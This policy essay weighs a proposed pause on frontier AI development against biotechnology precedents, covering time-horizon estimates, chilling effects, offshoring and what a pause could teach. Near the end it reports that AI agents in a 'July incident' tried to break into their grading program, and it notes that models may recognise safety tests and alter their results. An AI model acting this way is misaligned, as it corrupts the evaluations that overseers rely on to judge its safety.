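The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. None of these commitments requires a company to delay training, wait before using a model or hold back a release. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called it morally binding. Companies could satisfy it by giving an outside auditor much less access than Amodei wants evaluators to have.

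The administration prefers this approach to legislation. The vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). The White House has also proposed a national framework that would override state AI laws and create no new regulator (AGORA, *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, 2026). Congress has not enacted it. Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, with companies still liable for harm caused by their carelessness even when they comply.

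States have gone further than Congress. California's SB 53, for example, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, but it does not limit how fast they work.

Public Citizen and other nonprofits are also seeking a pause through the courts. On 12 November, according to Claims Journal (2026), they sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the companies' own warnings about the danger. A judge would decide whether to grant the pause and on what terms.

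### The case against slowing down

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Trump on AI, accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning it wants rules that would protect it from competitors. He has likened its proposals to a DMV, the American office that issues driving licenses. Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller ones (Fortune, 2026). Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training.

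The exemptions are a good answer for small start-ups but a less convincing one for a company about to reach the frontier, which would take on new costs just as it became a serious competitor. The French firms that held back on innovation just below 50 employees faced a similar threshold. Slowing everyone at the frontier could also preserve the existing leaders' advantage, whatever their motives.

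Fear that China would catch up is probably the most influential objection. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead. A six-week delay would use up roughly 12 to 23 per cent of that lead if Chinese developers kept working, and a year's pause could use up all of it. Whether they would catch up is uncertain. An agreement with China would reduce the problem, but The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that the president has ruled out such cooperation. Amodei nevertheless credits the White House with steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

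Slowing down could also delay treatments and economic growth. Amodei takes this concern seriously. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Suppose a future model would discover a treatment that saves 100,000 lives a year. A waiting period that delayed the treatment by 126 days would lead to about 35,000 preventable deaths. Doctors and scientists could keep using existing models in the meantime, so they would miss only the additional benefits of stronger ones. Those benefits might be very large, but a model that its developers could not control might also do great harm.

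## Which effects would recur under an AI pause

Any pause in AI development would, by design, delay some work. It might also chill permitted research, send development abroad or produce knowledge about safety, depending on conditions that held in only some of the biological cases.

### The length of the delay

Researchers often measure AI progress by a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take skilled humans. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report from the evaluator METR (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that time horizons on mostly software tasks double about every 110 days.

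The best public models can now handle tasks of up to 27 hours. At the ordinary growth rate of one doubling every 110 days, that limit would grow about 1.8 times in 90 days (2^(90/110)), to about 48 hours. After a 90-day halt to all progress, it would still be 27 hours.

| Halt to all progress | Doublings missed | Growth forgone |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0.13 | 1.1 times |
| Six weeks | 0.38 | 1.3 times |
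| 90 days | 0.82 | 1.8 times |
| Seven months, as in the 1974 moratorium | 1.9 | 3.8 times |
| One year | 3.3 | 10 times |

If growth then resumed at the old rate, horizons would stay 1.8 times shorter than without the halt, but only because each later model would arrive 90 days late. The loss would be smaller if companies kept planning experiments and building data centers during the halt, because they could catch up afterward.

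The doubling time estimate is fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, so the growth forgone in 90 days would be a factor of about 1.7 to 1.9.

The value of a 1.8-fold gain is harder to estimate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The relation was steadier above 30 minutes, so this matters less for today's models. A larger problem is that software benchmarks may be a poor guide to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that extrapolations from METR's measure put horizons at 33 times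 what OpenAI observes in its own work and 41 times what Google observes. A constant overstatement would leave the 1.8 figure unchanged. But Naam also reports that OpenAI's in-house horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted, so practical users might lose less from a halt than the table suggests.

A narrower pause would forgo fewer benefits because other research would continue. While Anthropic postpones pretraining its next model for six weeks, its researchers can still run experiments and improve existing models. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by two or three days, which is probably a slight underestimate. At METR's rate, three days of growth is less than 2 per cent.

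Waiting periods before a model can help build the next one have more effect. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay AI that fully automates AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four.

The effect of a cap on computing power is less certain. Davidson (2026) points out in *Updates from METR report* that AI labor has already roughly doubled the pace of progress without a shortage of computing power slowing it. Progress might therefore continue for some time on a fixed supply of chips. But some improvements may appear only in larger training runs, which a cap would prevent.

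### Definitions that could chill permitted work

The American policy on dangerous pathogens deters permitted research because it defines restricted work vaguely and its penalties are severe. An AI rule could do the same, depending on whether it defines restricted work by computing power, by what a model can do, or by how people use the model.

Computing power is the easiest of the three to check. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A university laboratory with 100 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, could perform about 10²³ operations in a month. At that rate, it would need about 80 years to reach the threshold. A limit at this level would exempt nearly all academic work, and scientists could tell in advance that it did not apply to them.

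This protection could weaken over time. If the computation needed to reach a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a regulator who wanted to keep restricting that ability would have to cut the limit to a thousandth of its original level in a little over six years. The university uses that much computation in a month. A rule could also affect small laboratories immediately if it counted the original developer's computation against anyone who later adapted the model. A hospital that adjusted a large open model to read scans would then need permission, even if it used only a few chips. Counting only the computation the hospital added would avoid this.

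Defining the restricted work by what a model can do targets the danger more directly but is harder to apply. A model for designing vaccines might be restricted because it does well on a test of dangerous biology, even if it is far from the frontier at everything else. Safety researchers sometimes train small models to deceive so that they can study how deception arises, and a ban on deceptive models could stop them. The 2014 funding pause caused a similar problem when it held up animal models that scientists needed for testing treatments. Developers also cannot be sure before a training run what abilities the model will have. Lifland wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, but expects disputed judgment calls because the science of risk assessment is immature. A rule that applied only to models with both a high general score and a very large training run would spare most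 specialized and experimental work.

Anthropic's 14-day wait restricts how the company uses a new model. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the company's commitment not to apply the model to "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models." This spares medicine and safety research in principle, but the word "aimed" makes the rule depend on a researcher's purpose. Someone who studies why models ignore instructions may find a way to make them more useful as well as safer. Amodei acknowledges that using AI to improve AI covers a wide range, from writing code that filters data to building a successor without human help. A cautious manager might stop permitted safety projects that resemble capabilities research, while a less cautious one might relabel capabilities research as safety research.

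Such a rule would probably chill little research at universities and hospitals if it applied only to frontier companies, as Amodei proposes. Those companies can afford lawyers, and embedded evaluators could settle doubtful cases within days if the law gave them that role. The pause would still affect outside scientists directly, because limits on release would make them wait for stronger models.

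### Whether development would move abroad

Moving AI training to another country would be harder than freezing an embryo and sending it to Mexico, as John Zhang's team did. A company would need chips, electricity and buildings in the new country, and a government could see much of this happening. A short pause would give the company little reason to start building abroad. A company that already had data centers in several countries could move a training run between them more easily, but a law could bind the company wherever it trained. The 2014 pathogen pause similarly applied to federal money wherever scientists spent it.

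*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a RAND study (Vermeer, 2024), explains why physical assets matter. Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons concentrated on things inspectors could monitor, such as fissile material and missiles, because a government could not take back a leaked secret. American export controls on encryption software, which lasted until around 2000, had fewer physical assets to target. Motivated users abroad obtained strong encryption anyway, and there is some evidence that American firms lost sales to competitors in countries without the controls.

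Training a frontier AI model depends on chips, but the finished model is a file that a thief can copy. A limit on training is therefore harder to escape by moving abroad than a limit on using a model that already exists.

Offshoring would more likely mean that foreign developers kept working while American ones stopped, as happened in stem cell research. If Amodei's estimate of the American lead is right, a 90-day halt would use up between a quarter and a half of it.

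Amodei would protect the American lead with export controls, but these work only if few chips get through. American prosecutors have charged people with smuggling Nvidia chips to China. The effect depends on the scale of the smuggling, since a frontier training run needs far more chips than most other uses. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. Lifland would have the United States pause first, partly to show China that it was serious. Under this plan, if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

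Chinese developers are already advancing, so their progress during an American pause would not by itself show that the pause had moved work abroad. Better evidence would be customers, researchers or investors switching to Chinese companies because of the pause. A pause might even slow Chinese developers if they rely on American methods or on the outputs of American models.

### What a pause would teach

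Amodei's case for slowing down now depends on what researchers could learn. When people proposed a pause in 2023, he writes, the question was "what would you do with the extra time?" Models then could not act coherently on their own and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks, so studying their dangers was like trying to understand human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it goes wrong.

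Amodei thinks waiting was very unlikely to yield a useful answer in 2023 and is much more likely to now. The July incident supports this, because researchers could hardly have studied how a swarm of agents cooperates in an attack before such agents existed. But he probably understates how much researchers could learn from weaker models. By his own account, he was working on AI risks by 2016, when models were far less capable than in 2023.

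The argument also creates a difficulty for a long pause. If researchers learned little about the models of 2026 from those of 2023, they may learn little about much stronger models from today's. Safety researchers would need the newest models, which a complete halt would prevent anyone from building. The NIH avoided a similar problem by letting biologists continue under containment, and their work produced most of the evidence that recombinant DNA was safe. The closest equivalent for AI is to train a somewhat stronger model, give it to safety researchers first and decide what to do after they have studied it. But biologists could keep testing the same laboratory strain for years, whereas each new AI model may behave differently from the last, so the safety evidence would go out of date faster.

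Companies might also spend the time on capabilities, since a pause on training does not oblige them to move researchers to safety work. They hope to speed up safety research with AI, but AI may help capabilities research more. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. They do better at coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but much safety research can't be checked that way.

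AI companies might not share what they learned during a pause as openly as biologists did. The virologists who tested polyoma DNA published their results, and the NIH's advisory committee eventually discussed changes to its rules in open meetings. When METR examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. This is a sensible reason, since publishing the details might speed up the race, but outsiders could not fully check what a company learned during a pause if it made similar redactions. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, notes that Amodei concedes a similar point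 about Anthropic's safety reports, writing that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit."

Others object that the proposed delays are too short to learn enough. Häggström compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, where the driver has to stop, not just slow down. Even if six more generations of Anthropic's models each waited 14 days, the total delay would be only 84 days. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Lifland doubts that researchers are that close to knowing how to align superintelligent AI. Neither can point to a measured rate of progress on alignment, so the length of a useful pause is a guess. A pause that ended when safeguards passed a stated test would depend less on that guess than one with a fixed end date.

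### How scholars compare AI with biotechnology

Vermeer compares AI with four technologies whose governance people have proposed as a model for it.

| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety or security risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Military and civilian uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| High barriers to entry | Yes | Decreasing | No | No |
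| Physical assets to control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Vermeer does not choose a single historical analogy for AI, because AI systems vary. He thinks genetic engineering may be the most useful guide if AI turns out to be dangerous and easy to build. Frontier AI currently needs enormous resources, has military uses and depends on chips that governments can track, so by these criteria it is closer to nuclear technology. Predictions about a frontier AI pause are therefore weaker if they rely only on precedents from biology.

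Vermeer also concludes that an AI moratorium is unlikely to succeed without agreement about the risks. The recombinant DNA moratorium worked because a small group of researchers broadly agreed that there was a danger and kept to technical questions. Scientists could not agree in the same way about editing the DNA of human embryos, which raised ethical questions and involved many more people. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the first gene-edited babies despite earlier calls for a moratorium, and a court later sentenced him to three years in prison. Even many signatories of the 2023 AI letter ignored it. Vermeer allows that a serious incident might change this. The July attack and the employees' letter have since led more of the industry to favor slowing down, but it has not agreed on terms.

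In *The Asilomar Conference*, a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Grace (2015) asked whether Asilomar was a precedent for preparing for AI risk. Grace judged the dangers of recombinant DNA and AI about equally speculative, but those of AI more novel because doctors already knew how to respond to a new disease. Respected biologists had led the call for caution about recombinant DNA, whereas AI researchers rarely led such calls in 2015. That difference has largely disappeared, as the heads of leading AI laboratories are now among those asking for limits. Grace also found that most of the Asilomar precautions had little value unless the feared danger was real. The moratorium probably contributed nothing to the science, but better laboratory safety was useful anyway. Protecting AI model weights from theft would also be worthwhile even if AI never escaped human control.

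Some critics think Asilomar is a bad model because experts decided which questions counted. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) applies this criticism to the Future of Life Institute, which held an invitation-only AI conference at Asilomar in 2017 and later wrote the pause letter. The paper argues that the institute's approach limited public involvement and strengthened the industry's control over regulation. The approach also promoted longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future is a moral priority. The paper reports that many of the original Asilomar organizers attended a meeting in 2000 which concluded that the model no longer suited biotechnology, because opinions had become polarized and scientists had acquired commercial interests in the outcome.

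Berg, by contrast, credited Asilomar's success to its focus on plausible risks that experts could address. Both views may be right, since a narrow agenda made agreement easier and left out questions that later divided the public over modified crops. AI companies have far more money at stake than the biologists of 1975 did, so the criticism applies more strongly to them. The citizens' board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, is a better precedent for public involvement, and it eventually let the research go ahead under stricter rules.

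### Where the comparison breaks down

Most American restrictions on biology worked through public funding. Frontier AI companies get their money from customers and investors, so a federal funding pause would mainly hurt universities, which are among the least likely to train a frontier model. An effective pause would need a law or an agreement among the companies. Investors could also resist it. According to Parekh, Anthropic's shares had dipped below their $83 offering price the week before it announced its training delay. They rose on the news, but one morning's trading is weak evidence of how shareholders would react to a long halt.

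Military interest makes an AI pause harder to negotiate. The Asilomar organizers could leave weapons off the agenda, and Grace quotes Baltimore saying that natural organisms are still more promising as weapons than artificial ones. Governments think AI could give them a decisive military advantage, so they might exempt their own armed forces from a pause or suspect a rival of doing so. An inspector could not easily tell a military training run from a civilian one by looking at the chips.

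AI is also moving much faster than biology did. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes METR's finding that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, describes political institutions as very slow, and the US government's latest pathogen policy came out more than ten months late. In ten months at the current rate, AI time horizons would grow almost sevenfold. A badly designed AI rule could therefore hold back much useful work before anyone corrected it, and a late one could fail to address the danger at all.

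Finally, the harm may come from the AI system's own actions. A modified bacterium might spread, but it could not recognize a safety test or try to change the result. In the July incident, OpenAI's agents tried to break into the program that graded them. A capable model passing a safety test is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a mouse staying healthy after swallowing recombinant bacteria. Evaluators would need evidence the model could not easily influence, such as records of its internal activity, and part of any pause would have to be used to make the methods for gathering that evidence reliable.
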